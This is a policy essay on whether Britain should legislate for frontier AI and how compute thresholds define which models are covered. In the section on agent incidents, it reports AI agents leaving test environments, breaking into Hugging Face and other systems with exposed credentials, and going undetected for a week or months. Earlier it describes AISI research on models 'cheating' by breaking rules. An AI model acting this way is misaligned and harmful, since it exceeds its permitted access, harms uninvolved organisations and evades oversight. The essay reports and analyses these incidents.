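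Burnham also had a letter from AISI's directors, dated the previous day. De Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) warned that AI companies were using AI to build their next models and that this seemed to be speeding up development. They wrote that it was highly uncertain whether AI could eventually build better AI without people, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. Burnham read out their conclusion that capabilities might advance faster than anyone's ability to oversee and control them, which they also called highly uncertain. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* quotes another passage, in which they found "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for substantially more capable systems.

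Burnham's main response was diplomatic. Britain would hold the presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027, and he wanted its members to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI at their summit that November. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists four aims for the compact: people should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and intervene; developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly; independent experts should be able to check how developers manage the risks; and AI should serve the public good and stay out of the hands of bad actors. Burnham also set up a Cabinet committee on AI, with himself as chair.

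When the MPs asked about an AI bill, he indicated that international principles should come first, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). He gave no timetable, but accepted that governments might have to introduce safeguards before the summit. He said the cyber bill did not fully deal with the problem. For now, he asked the companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent tests, though they were free to decline.

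### Access to models and company pledges

AISI has no legal powers, but companies have voluntarily given it wide access to their models. In August 2026 Narayan said that Britain was the only country outside the United States with access to almost every frontier model from the major Western companies. AISI's researchers receive many of these models before the public does. The institute's annual budget is about eight times that of its American counterpart, according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

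Through this testing, AISI has studied what it calls cheating, when a model goes outside its task or breaks clear rules in its instructions. Mondaq reports that AISI's research suggests cheating may become harder to detect and more damaging as models improve. Developers can act on such findings, and governments can use them to prepare. AISI could not learn as much if it had to wait until a model was on sale.

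But AISI's access depends on decisions by companies and the US government. In September the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from AISI, and the Liberal Democrat leader, Ed Davey, raised the matter in the Commons, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. The Trump administration had also blocked non-US testing bodies from examining frontier models. In his October speech Narayan announced that AISI had resumed testing, including of Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

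If Anthropic was following orders from the American government when it withheld its model, the interruption is not evidence that the company had lost interest in cooperating, and a British law might not have helped. A statute would protect AISI better against a company's change of mind than against a dispute between governments, because Parliament can require a company to give AISI access as a condition of doing business in Britain but cannot release an American company from an order by its own government. The company might obey that order and pay a British fine, or keep the model off the British market.

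Companies have changed their minds about other promises. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen of them signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They agreed to publish how they would assess severe risks, to say what level of risk would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. This resembled a regulatory limit, except that each company set its own limit and judged its own compliance.

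Anthropic had earlier pledged in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, but it dropped that pledge when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. Under the new version, it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The change is hard to reconcile with what the company had signed in Seoul, but it makes commercial sense because a pause is most expensive when a rival is close behind. The company might also doubt that stopping alone would then make anyone safer.

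Even so, companies sometimes pause without a firm duty to do so. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay the first stage of training a new model by at least six weeks to improve its safeguards. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reports that he called this a very substantial delay in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. OpenAI had also recently delayed work.

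In the same essay, Amodei asked Congress for compulsory rules that would make developers assess their risks and admit outside evaluators, and would let the US government halt the development of a model too powerful to contain easily. This is consistent with the loss of the earlier pledge, since a company gives up less by stopping when the law makes its rivals stop too. Large companies may also favour regulation because it could keep out competitors. Whittlestone and colleagues warned in 2024 that rules on frontier models might make it harder for new companies to enter the market.

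### The agent incidents

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had left a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. The models reached the database behind Hugging Face's live service. OpenAI later found that they had also used exposed credentials on other public services. Anthropic then reviewed its own tests and found that its models had compromised the systems of three organisations. It blamed a misunderstanding with an outside partner that had left the models connected to the internet, and did not think the models had deliberately escaped.

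Breese describes reports that American companies' agents also attacked public bodies in Australia, the United States and Canada. The Australian case involved a portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme.

The companies were slow to notice what had happened. FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails* describes a letter in which ten members of Congress from both parties said OpenAI did not know for about a week that its models had broken into Hugging Face. They argued that the public could not rely on companies to choose which incidents to report. Neal Swaelens, who runs the company Manifold Security, told Infosecurity Magazine that the Medicare incident had taken months to detect and disclose. He concluded of the British proposals that a duty to report incidents will achieve little unless developers also monitor what their agents are doing.

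A defender of voluntary arrangements could point out that both companies disclosed what they found, and that OpenAI's disclosure led to Anthropic's. Anthropic might not have searched its records otherwise. This is a benefit of openness, which harsh penalties for every accident might discourage. But the organisations whose computers the agents entered had not agreed to take part in the tests. They depended on a company in another country to notice its mistake and tell them.

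Rough notes that the British government responded by planning a team, which Computer Weekly compared to first responders, to deal with such incidents. The government also began using frontier models to find weaknesses in its own systems. Narayan said in October that a central monitoring service had helped cut the time to fix known weaknesses from 50 days to eight. These defences are worthwhile for systems an agent might enter, but they do nothing to keep it inside the developer's test environment.

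### How far the evidence meets the conditions

There is now a good case that existing mitigations are inadequate, at least for accidents during development. Several agents escaped from test environments that their developers believed were secure, and some developers took a long time to find out. AISI's directors doubt that current safety techniques will work for much more capable systems, but their letter is mainly a warning about the future, and they stressed their uncertainty. The evidence on criminal misuse is weaker because investigators have not publicly traced the DWP attack to a frontier model.

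The government has also identified some targeted measures. CLTR's list from 2024, Burnham's aims for the G20 and Amodei's requests to Congress overlap a good deal, especially on openness about risks and outside checks. This agreement between a think tank, a prime minister and the head of a frontier company suggests where a law might begin. However, none of them has identified a proven way to keep control of systems much more capable than today's. A statute cannot require developers to use a technique that does not yet exist, though it can require them to assess the risk of losing control, or to wait.

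The British test for legislating is most clearly met on the question of confidence in voluntary measures. DSIT asked whether "all relevant parties" would carry them out effectively, so a single important failure should count. Anthropic gave up its pledge to pause, and AISI lost access to important models for a time. Even Narayan's favourable account of that access covered only Western companies, although some of the leading models come from China. The American restrictions are weaker evidence for a British law, for the reason already given, but they still suggest that AISI's access is fragile.

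Existing legal powers probably fall short, although ministers have not tested them fully. They have not used section 248, but it mainly targets illegal AI-generated content, which has little to do with agents escaping during tests. The cyber bill mostly places duties on the organisations that might be attacked. It did not yet cover even government services such as the DWP's, and ministers promised only an amendment requiring a review of whether it should. According to the Computer Weekly article, the government had indicated that frontier AI needed an Act of Parliament. If so, ministers have largely conceded this condition.

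The remaining condition, that a law would reduce risk significantly without undue harm to innovation and competition, is the hardest to judge. Whether it is met depends on the law. Requiring a handful of companies to report serious incidents and give AISI's testers access would cost them little compared with their other expenses, whereas requiring a licence for each new model might delay useful products and protect the companies already in the market. It is reasonable for the government to seek evidence of those effects before choosing licensing, but less reasonable to delay the reporting and testing duty until it is confident about every form that regulation might take.

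Burnham would settle common international principles before turning to a British bill, a reason for waiting that is not on the 2024 list. DSIT thought then that domestic and international approaches should "develop in tandem". Burnham's order has some merit, since most frontier developers are abroad and would prefer one set of rules to several. But the United States belongs to the G20, and Donald Trump has dismissed the need for international guardrails, so the Manchester summit may agree on very little. Before November 2027, Britain could require developers to report incidents and give AISI access without contradicting any of the four aims Burnham has set for the compact.

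## Training compute as a measure of how powerful a model is

Even a simple duty to report incidents or give AISI access must specify which developers it covers. Legislators in Europe and the United States have usually started with training compute because developers can work it out before they train a model. Legislators care about what the model can do, but that is difficult to establish before it exists.

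### Two ways to calculate it

In its guidelines on the AI Act, the European Commission (2025) describes one method based on the hardware and another based on the model. The hardware method multiplies four quantities:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips and L is the time they run, in seconds. H is the peak speed of each chip in FLOP per second, and U is utilisation, the share of that peak the chips achieve on average. In one of the Commission's examples, an unnamed language model took 370,000 chip-hours to train on Nvidia H100 chips, each of which can perform at most 989 trillion operations a second. At 50 percent utilisation, the model's training compute comes to about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP.

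Utilisation is the hardest of the four to know, because chips spend part of a training run waiting for data from memory or from each other. *Estimation*, in which the research organisation Epoch AI explains how it compiles its database of models, gives 30 to 50 percent as typical for large runs. Developers can measure their own utilisation, but outsiders usually have to guess.

The other method needs no information about chips. For most large language models, the Commission uses an approximation:

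C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. The six is approximately the number of operations per parameter needed to train on one token. To process the token, the computer uses each parameter in roughly one multiplication and one addition. It then works backwards through the model to find out how each parameter should change, which takes about four more operations per parameter.

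Suppose a developer trains a model with 405 billion parameters on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

This is nearly four times the AI Act's threshold of 10^25, but well below the 10^26 threshold in an executive order that President Biden issued in 2023 and President Trump later revoked. The hardware method should give a similar answer. For example, 16,000 H100s at 40 percent utilisation would need about 69 days to do this much computation. Someone who knew the number of chips and the training dates but not the utilisation could only say that the total was probably between 2.8 and 4.7 × 10^25.

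The formula needs an adjustment for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Epoch AI counts only those active parameters. Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, for example, has 397 billion parameters in total and 17 billion active for each token, as its name indicates. Using the total would overstate its training compute by a factor of about 23.

### Scaling laws and the case for compute

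Training compute is a useful sign of capability because of scaling laws. In pre-training, the first and usually longest stage, a language model learns to predict the next token in a large body of text, and its loss measures how bad its predictions are. Caputo (2025) explains in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that loss falls so regularly as compute and data increase that companies can roughly forecast a model's performance before they train it. Compute and data have to grow in the right proportion, since extra compute achieves little without extra data.

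*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) uses a scaling law in which loss is proportional to C^−0.15, where C is training compute. Under this law, 14.4 percent more compute lowers the loss by 2 percent, and ten times as much lowers it by 29 percent. To lower it by another 29 percent, the developer would have to multiply the compute by ten again.

Heim and Koessler (2024) argued in *Training Compute Thresholds* that compute was the most suitable measure for finding the general-purpose models that regulators should examine. Their main reason was that more compute tends to mean lower loss, lower loss tends to mean greater capability, and a more capable model can do more damage if someone misuses it or if it fails after many people have come to rely on it.

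The other reasons were practical. Compute is a single number that a developer can calculate easily. It is also available early, because developers plan a run in detail before booking tens of thousands of chips, so a law can require protection against theft before training starts. Compute is fairly hard to manipulate. A developer can train a model to do badly or well on a particular test, but if it cuts compute without improving its methods, it will get a weaker model. Runs that use more compute also cost more, so a high enough threshold exempts most universities and start-ups. Heim and Koessler estimated that renting the chips would cost about $70 million for a run of 10^26 FLOP and about $7 million for one of 10^25. They called the rental price they used rather optimistic, and left out the cost of staff and earlier experiments.

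They also argued that outsiders could check the figure. A cloud company knows how many chips its customer used and for how long, and can report this without seeing the model or the training data. Outsiders without such records have to estimate the figure. Even Epoch AI's most confident estimates may be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, and its speculative ones, such as that for OpenAI's GPT-4, by a factor of 31. A regulator would therefore need a legal right to see the records of developers or their cloud providers.

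Heim and Koessler described training compute as a "very crude proxy" for risk, because the links from compute to loss, from loss to capability and from capability to risk are all imperfect. They recommended a compute threshold only as an initial filter and did not claim that a model above it was dangerous. A developer whose model crossed the threshold would tell the government, test the model and assess its risks, and the test results would determine which safeguards it needed. They compared this with the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires online platforms with 45 million or more monthly users in the EU to assess their risks. A large number of users is a good reason to examine a platform, even though it does not make the platform harmful.

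They also did not want compute to decide most questions in AI law. A recruitment tool trained with little compute can still discriminate against applicants, so rules on discrimination should apply regardless of compute. The Commission also acknowledges the measure's limits, calling it an "imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities" but the most appropriate one for now, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*.

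### Sara Hooker's critique

The computer scientist Sara Hooker thinks even this gives compute too much weight. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024) concluded that the thresholds then in force were "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". She was then head of Cohere For AI, and Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* presented her arguments to policymakers. Cohere builds AI models, so it had a commercial interest in the question.

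Hooker pointed out that small models increasingly beat much larger ones. Falcon 180B, with 180 billion parameters, did worse than the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. On a public leaderboard of open models, the best average score among models with up to 13 billion parameters rose from about 39 percent to 77 percent in two years. She attributed such gains to cleaner data and better training methods, which add little compute.

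Comparisons in which a new small model beats an older, larger one are weaker evidence against compute thresholds than they seem, because they measure size in parameters rather than training compute. A developer can train a small model on so much text that it uses more compute than a bigger one. The Commission's guidelines list a model with 600 million parameters that took 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP to train, and another with 3.8 billion that took only 7.5 × 10^22. A new small model that beats an old large one may also still be far behind the best models of its own time. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* replies to critics that frontier language models "have consistently been those trained with the most compute".

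Hooker made a stronger argument when she wrote that nobody could reliably predict which abilities would appear at which amount of compute. Researchers can forecast loss quite well, but a legislator wants to know when a model will be able to design a pathogen or break into a bank's computer systems, and nobody can work that out from loss. Governments had not explained why they chose 10^25 or 10^26 instead of some other number. Compute also doesn't account for safety training. Two models with the same training compute may present very different risks if only one developer teaches its model to refuse dangerous requests.

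Another problem is that different kinds of model need different amounts of compute. Biden's executive order set a lower threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as the order of building blocks in a protein. A model called xTrimoPGLM soon used six times that much, although Hooker saw no sign that it was much riskier than earlier models. A developer could also have avoided the lower threshold by keeping biological data below half of the total. Multilingual models need extra compute for each language they cover, so they might cross a general threshold without being unusually good at anything dangerous.

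### Algorithmic progress

Heim and Koessler agreed with Hooker that better methods would weaken any fixed threshold. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) had also warned that progress in hardware and software would gradually erode many forms of compute governance. If efficiency improves r times a year, an ability that first took C FLOP will take C / r^t after t years. Starting from 10^26 FLOP, the numbers fall quickly:

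| Years later | Efficiency improves 3 times a year | Efficiency improves 6 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^23 |

A developer could reproduce the ability with less than 10^25 FLOP after about 25 months at the slower rate, or about 15 months at the faster one. Chips also get cheaper, and Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the computation a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years. With both effects combined, a training run that cost $70 million would cost about $4 million two years later at the slower rate and about $1 million at the faster one. Many more organisations could afford that, including some that regulators don't know about.

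Both rates are assumptions, and the true rate may lie outside the range between them. The estimate depends partly on whether algorithmic progress includes better training data and methods that developers apply after pre-training. The rate can also differ between abilities, so a figure for predicting text may not hold for writing malicious code. Test scores do not establish the rate either. The doubling on Hooker's leaderboard shows that small models improved, but not how much less compute a developer would have needed to reach the old score. Pistillo and Villalobos warn that their figures for savings from particular techniques come from experiments that were not designed to measure those savings. The uncertainty also grows each year. The two columns in the table differ by a factor of four after two years and eight after three.

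Heim and Koessler expected this drift to be gradual and did not regard it as evasion, since a developer that finds a better method has done nothing wrong. Meanwhile, the largest training runs have kept growing. Epoch AI estimates that training compute has grown by a factor of 4.4 a year since 2010, mostly because developers spend more. A fixed threshold will therefore probably continue to cover the companies that spend the most, but miss cheaper models that match the frontier of two years ago. This matters little if the aim is to watch the most advanced models for new dangers, but a good deal if a particular ability, such as planning a biological attack, is dangerous whoever has it.

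### Reinforcement learning after pre-training

Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training compute. Developers also fine-tune a model afterwards, for example to make it follow instructions, but in 2024 this usually took about 1 percent as much compute as pre-training. Apart from a small robotics model, the highest figure they knew of was 14 percent. Counting fine-tuning would hardly have changed the total, and regulators would have had to measure thousands of slightly different versions of the same model.

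Since then developers have made much more use of reinforcement learning, in which a model tries to solve problems and the training process strengthens whatever led to good answers. This can take a lot of compute because the model has to write out many long attempts, most of which may fail. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) reports experiments on how best to divide a fixed amount of compute between pre-training and reinforcement learning. The best share for reinforcement learning rose from about 20 percent of total compute in a model with 50 million parameters to about 28 percent, or 39 percent of the pre-training compute, in one with 680 million. Small departures from the best split made little difference, but the upward trend was robust.

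These experiments show that 1 percent is no longer a safe assumption, though they don't show how much compute frontier companies use, because the largest model tested was about 600 times smaller than the 405-billion-parameter example. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) still gives less than 1 percent as the typical figure for fine-tuning. That may be right for a customer who adapts a finished model to its own documents, but it is little help to a regulator estimating the compute used in the developer's own reinforcement learning.

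A project at the information company Thomson Reuters shows how much later training can add. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team further trained Qwen, the finished open-weight model mentioned above. They never used more than 368 chips at a time. The final run lasted three weeks and cost less than $450,000 in chip time, although the whole project cost about $40 million. In the team's own tests, the average score rose from 73.0 to 78.5 percent, close to the 79.5 percent of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. If a law counted only pre-training, the new model would have the same training compute as the original, despite its higher score.

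Chen and colleagues' result is evidence that training a model to do skilled professional work has become cheaper. It is weaker evidence that the same is true of the abilities governments fear most, and it does not show that $450,000 now buys a dangerous frontier model. They relied on pre-training that another developer had already paid for, and many of their tests concerned law and tax. In coding, which is closer to cyber-attack, Thomson scored 39.9 percent, compared with 57.4 percent for Opus 4.8 and 43.9 percent for the original Qwen.

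It may also become harder to say where pre-training ends. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) compares the usual separate stages with a method that mixes reinforcement learning with mid-training, which is further training on selected material. In small experiments, the mixed method did better at low and high budgets, but separate stages sometimes did better at medium ones. If large developers adopt something similar, a law that counts only pre-training will have to divide a single process in two, and developers will have a reason to move compute to the part that isn't counted.

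A developer should therefore count all the compute it uses to train a model, as the AI Act already requires. Not every customer who modifies the model needs to recalculate the total. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, someone who modifies another company's model takes on a provider's duties under the Act only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute.

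Pistillo and Villalobos would count fine-tuning compute toward the threshold only if it exceeds 15 percent of the compute used to train the original model. They reasoned that a 2 percent fall in loss is about the smallest that researchers can reliably distinguish from chance, and that achieving it takes 14.4 percent more compute. If the threshold is 10^26 FLOP and a developer has trained a model with 9 × 10^25 FLOP, fine-tuning it with another 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP would add 17 percent, which would count and bring the model over the threshold. Fine-tuning with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP would add only 13 percent and would not count, even though the total would be 1.02 × 10^26 FLOP.

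Any such percentage is a compromise. The 15 percent comes from a scaling law for pre-training, and other kinds of training can improve a model more with less compute. Pistillo and Villalobos themselves mention a method that greatly improved performance on practical tasks using 0.1 to 1 percent of the original compute.

### Compute spent when the model runs

Developers can also improve results without further training by using more compute for inference, which means running the finished model. The model may write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, or produce a hundred answers from which another program picks the best. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that 100 to 1,000 times the usual inference compute can replace about 100 times as much training compute. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP might then perform like one trained with 10^26. For mathematics and coding, they think 100,000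 to a million times more inference compute can replace 1,000 to 10,000 times more training compute.

*Beyond Training* (2026) reviews the existing compute thresholds and finds that each depends on training compute and none attaches a duty to inference. Caputo argued in early 2025 that gains from pre-training seemed to be shrinking, partly because developers were running short of good text, and he expected companies to turn to reasoning instead. More companies might then reach the frontier by different routes, which would make them harder to track. He acknowledged that experts disagreed about whether pre-training had stalled. Even if it hasn't, a threshold can miss dangerous models if inference adds enough to the abilities of a model just below the threshold.

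Legislators cannot just add inference compute to the training total, because it depends on what users do after release. The same model might spend a fraction of a second on one question and a week on another. Cost offers some protection, since a thousandfold increase in inference compute is unaffordable for everyday conversations with millions of people, but it is less of a deterrent to a well-funded attacker with one valuable target. It makes more sense to account for inference in the tests that follow the initial filter. Heim and Koessler thought testers should try to draw out a model's full abilities, which testers could do by giving it plenty of time and computation.

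### Learning from a larger model

Distillation lets a developer reuse some of the compute behind an existing model. A large "teacher" model produces examples, and a smaller "student" model learns from them. According to Pistillo and Villalobos, a distilled model can be up to about ten times smaller than its teacher. In one experiment they cite, the best student models used 60 percent less compute than ordinary models that performed equally well. They suggest that regulators allow for up to a tenfold saving when calculating a distilled model's compute. Model expansion, in which a developer enlarges a trained model instead of training a larger one from scratch, saves between 20 and 76 percent of the compute by their account.

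The Commission's guidelines cover distillation only in part. A developer must count the compute it used to generate training examples that are not publicly accessible, including any it discarded, but not the compute used to train the teacher model. For example, the 405-billion-parameter model from earlier might generate a trillion tokens to train a 40-billion-parameter student. Generating text takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so this step uses 8.1 × 10^23 FLOP. Training the student on those tokens uses another 2.4 × 10^23. The student's total is about 10^24, a tenth of the AI Act's threshold, and excludes the 3.8 × 10^25 used to train the teacher. Even if the developer generated ten times as much text and kept only the best tenth, the total would be 8.3 × 10^24, still below the threshold.

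Without the exemption, a student would inherit its teacher's compute, and a tiny model that answers questions about train times might count as a frontier model because a frontier model had written its training examples. Distillation is also better at spreading abilities than at creating new ones. Chen and colleagues avoided large-scale distillation because it requires a stronger teacher, which the student can rarely surpass. A compute threshold could therefore still cover the teacher and give the government warning of its abilities, but it might miss students that acquire some of those abilities later.

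### What to include in the total

The early American rules left gaps in how fine-tuning was counted. Biden's order did not make clear whether it counted. SB 1047, the Californian bill that Ng opposed and the governor vetoed, would have counted fine-tuning of 3 × 10^25 FLOP or more, but apparently only if the original model was above 10^26 FLOP. A developer could have started with a model just below that threshold and added a great deal of training without it being counted. Hooker warned that such gaps would make the measure easy to manipulate.

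The Commission has since filled many of the gaps for the AI Act. Developers should generally count all compute that contributes to a model's abilities. A developer that merges several models or starts from an existing one must include the compute that went into them. It may leave out safety testing, failed experiments, and the training of reward models, which score answers during reinforcement learning. An operation counts the same at high or low numerical precision.

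Some of Hooker's questions remain difficult under any such list. She asked how a law should treat a product that passes a request through several models in turn, each below the threshold, or an agent that gets much of its ability from the tools it can use. The AI Act applies its threshold to individual models, but a user may encounter several working together. Adding up their compute would bring in many harmless products simply because they use many models, while treating the models separately may miss a capable combination.

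The Commission allows an error of up to 30 percent of the reported estimate, in part because developers may have to make the estimate before training is finished. A model estimated in good faith at 8 × 10^24 FLOP may therefore turn out to have used a little over 10^25. This error is tolerable if crossing the threshold means notifying a regulator and running some tests, but much less so if it means applying for a licence. Britain could copy the Commission's counting rules even if it chose a different threshold, so that a company selling in both markets would have to do the calculation only once.

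## Where to set a compute threshold and how to update it

Besides rules for counting the compute used by a model, a law needs to set the amount that triggers legal duties. For general-purpose models, lawmakers have mostly chosen 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP.

### The figures in law

Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* compares the European and American figures. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) sets out the Californian duties. South Korea's figure comes from its government's 2025 draft decree implementing the AI Basic Act.

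| Law | Threshold (FLOP) | What crossing it triggers |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Notify the European Commission, test the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, protect the model against theft |
| California, from January 2026 | 10^26 | Publish a transparency report and report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. Companies with revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and send the state summaries of risks from internal use |
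| New York, from January 2027 | 10^26 | Safety framework, transparency reports, incident reports, protection for whistleblowers |
| Illinois, mostly from January 2028 | 10^26 | Similar duties, with incident reports within 72 hours and yearly independent audits of large developers |
| South Korea (draft decree) | 10^26 | Assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, monitor for incidents |
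| US executive order of 2023 (revoked) | 10^26 | Tell the federal government about training plans, security measures and test results |

A model above the European compute threshold is presumed to pose systemic risk, though its developer can try to rebut that presumption. California's definition allows no rebuttal, since any foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations is a frontier model. A company becomes a frontier developer under Californian law as soon as it begins to train one.

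The EU's compute threshold is a tenth of the one in the three American states, and the EU has no revenue test. A small company that trains one very large model therefore has broadly the same duties in the EU as Google. The three states keep their heaviest duties for companies with revenue above $500 million, so their laws are narrower on both compute and revenue.

### Too low or too high

Because compute is an imperfect proxy for what a model can do, a low threshold covers many models that turn out to be harmless, and a high one misses some that are dangerous. No threshold avoids both mistakes, so lawmakers have to decide which they would rather make. That decision depends on what the law requires of a company above the threshold.

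Suppose, to use invented figures, that the required tests cost a developer $1 million per model and a lower threshold would cover 50 more models, for a total of $50 million. California counts more than $1 billion of damage as catastrophic, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The tests would be worth the cost if they had at least a 5 percent chance of preventing one such disaster. If the law instead required a licence that cost $10 million per model in fees and delay, the chance would have to be at least 50 percent. A low threshold is therefore reasonable for a duty to notify the government, and a much higher one for a duty to wait for permission.

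The example leaves out the regulator's workload, which may be the tighter limit. A body with thirty specialists could read a hundred notifications a year, but it could not thoroughly test a hundred models. If it tried, it would probably give too little attention to the few that mattered.

California's lawmakers knew that their choice would miss some models. In *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the legislature found that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might pose significant catastrophic risk in future, and that it might then need to pass another law. Waiting is defensible if the legislature can act before such a model does any damage. There is little time to act if anyone can download the model, because its developer cannot recall the copies.

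### How many models each figure would cover

A fixed compute threshold covers more models every year. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many more. They projected that the total compute used worldwide to train and run AI models would grow by a factor of about 4.1 a year, a weighted average of two estimates, 3.4 and 6.3, with three times as much weight on the lower one. They then assumed that 40 percent of the total would go to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30 percent in the following two years.

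Kumar and Manning then divided this training compute among models. They allowed the largest run of each year to take roughly 5 to 50 percent of it, a range based on past years. They based the split on a pattern they found in data from 2017 to 2023, in which each group of models ten times larger than the last received eight to thirteen times as much compute in total. They ran the calculation 1,000 times with different values for the uncertain quantities. The table gives the median result and, in brackets, the range that contained 90 percent of results.

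| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released by the end of the year, above 10^25 | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 117 (76–201) | 165 (103–306) |
| Released by the end of the year, above 10^26 | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 47 (27–81) | 81 (45–148) |
| Released by the end of the year, above 10^27 | 0 (0–0) | 2 (0–5) | 10 (1–20) | 27 (9–56) |
| New that year, within a factor of ten of the largest run | 14 (7–25) | 15 (6–29) | 16 (7–31) | 15 (7–35) |

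The first three rows are running totals, while the last row counts only new models, so the gap between the fixed thresholds and the last row is smaller than it looks. In 2028 the median total rises by 48 for the 10^25 threshold and by 34 for 10^26. For a regulator that mainly examines new models, the relevant comparison is between these increases and the 15 in the last row. The increases are still two or three times as large, and they grow each year.

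The last row hardly changes because it depends on shares of compute and not on the total. A simplified version of the calculation shows why. Suppose the largest run takes 16 percent of the year's training compute, all models within a factor of ten of it together take 90 percent, and their average size is 40 percent of the largest. Their number is then:

0.90 / (0.16 × 0.40) ≈ 14

Total compute does not appear in the sum, so it can quadruple without changing the answer, but the largest run's share matters a great deal. The sum would give 45 models if that run took 5 percent of training compute, and four or five if it took 50 percent. Kumar and Manning expected more companies to train at the largest scale, so for 2025 to 2028 they gave more weight to the lower shares in their range, which makes about 16 percent the typical value. The median is stable because they used the same assumption for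 all four years.

Kumar and Manning checked their method by applying it to the years from 2020 to 2023, and every actual count fell within the predicted range. This is a weak test because they had fitted the method to data from the same years, though they call the result considerable evidence. They also estimated that 23 models had passed 10^25 by the end of 2024, and Epoch AI had found 24. This is slightly stronger evidence, although they had supplied the size of that year's largest run themselves.

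The forecast's count differs from the number of models that any one law would cover, because it includes Chinese models that developers might not offer in Europe or America and leaves out companies that modify someone else's model. Epoch AI's database contains only notable models, so the forecast's medians are more likely to be too low than too high, particularly for models well behind the frontier.

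Later counts are sparse. In April 2025, Epoch AI's estimates put about 30 publicly available models above 10^25 and two above 10^26. After Illinois passed its law in July 2026, Mondaq put only "a handful" above 10^26 and cited projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Kumar and Manning's median forecast was seven by the end of 2025 and 24 a year later, so a handful in mid-2026 would suggest slower growth than they expected. But "a handful" is too vague to test the forecast, and developers do not always reveal how much compute they use.

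### Fixed, rising, falling and relative thresholds

A fixed threshold is easy to understand, and companies can plan around it, but the capability it corresponds to changes as training becomes more efficient. Suppose efficiency triples each year, the slower of the two rates in the earlier example. A model trained with just under 10^26 operations in 2028 would be as capable as one trained with nine times as much compute in 2026. The law would cover more models than it did at the start, and the most capable models below the threshold would also be more capable than before.

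Legislators who worry about the growing number of models may want the threshold to rise. One possible rate is 4.4 times a year, Epoch AI's estimate of the growth in training compute. Starting from 10^26, the threshold would reach about 1.9 × 10^27 after two years. With the gain in efficiency, a model just below it would match one that needed about 1.7 × 10^28 at the start. Companies could then release models far more capable than those the law was written to control, without having any duties under it.

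Those who worry about a particular ability have reason to lower the threshold over time. If a model needed 10^26 FLOP in 2026 to give real help to someone designing a pathogen, another might need only 1.1 × 10^25 in 2028. The threshold would have to fall that far to keep covering the same ability. On the median forecast, the number of models above it would increase from 24 to roughly 160, many of them far behind the frontier by then. A falling threshold eventually covers university laboratories and hobbyists, whom no regulator could supervise by asking for risk reports. At that point a government would do better to protect against the pathogen in other ways, such as having DNA suppliers screen their orders.

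A relative threshold updates automatically. Kumar and Manning suggest that a regulator could require reports on any model trained over the next three months with at least a tenth of the compute used to train the largest existing model. The regulator would have a fairly constant number of models to examine, and the rule would match the usual definition of a frontier model, which is also relative.

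It would also make one company's duties depend on what its rivals had done. A developer would not know whether its next model was within a factor of ten of the largest unless the regulator published a figure, and the regulator could not publish a reliable one without the right to see every developer's records. A very large training run by one company could also release all the others from their duties. If one company trained a model with 10^28 FLOP, the threshold would rise to 10^27 FLOP, and a model trained with 9 × 10^26 FLOP would no longer be covered, even though it was no safer than before.

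The opposite can happen when the leader slows down. Kumar and Manning calculated that 31 models came within a factor of ten of the largest run in 2024, about twice as many as in the years after it. They took 2024's largest run to be GPT-4o, at an estimated 3.8 × 10^25, which was below the previous year's record, so many models were close behind. Even with a relative threshold, a regulator would have had about twice the usual work that year.

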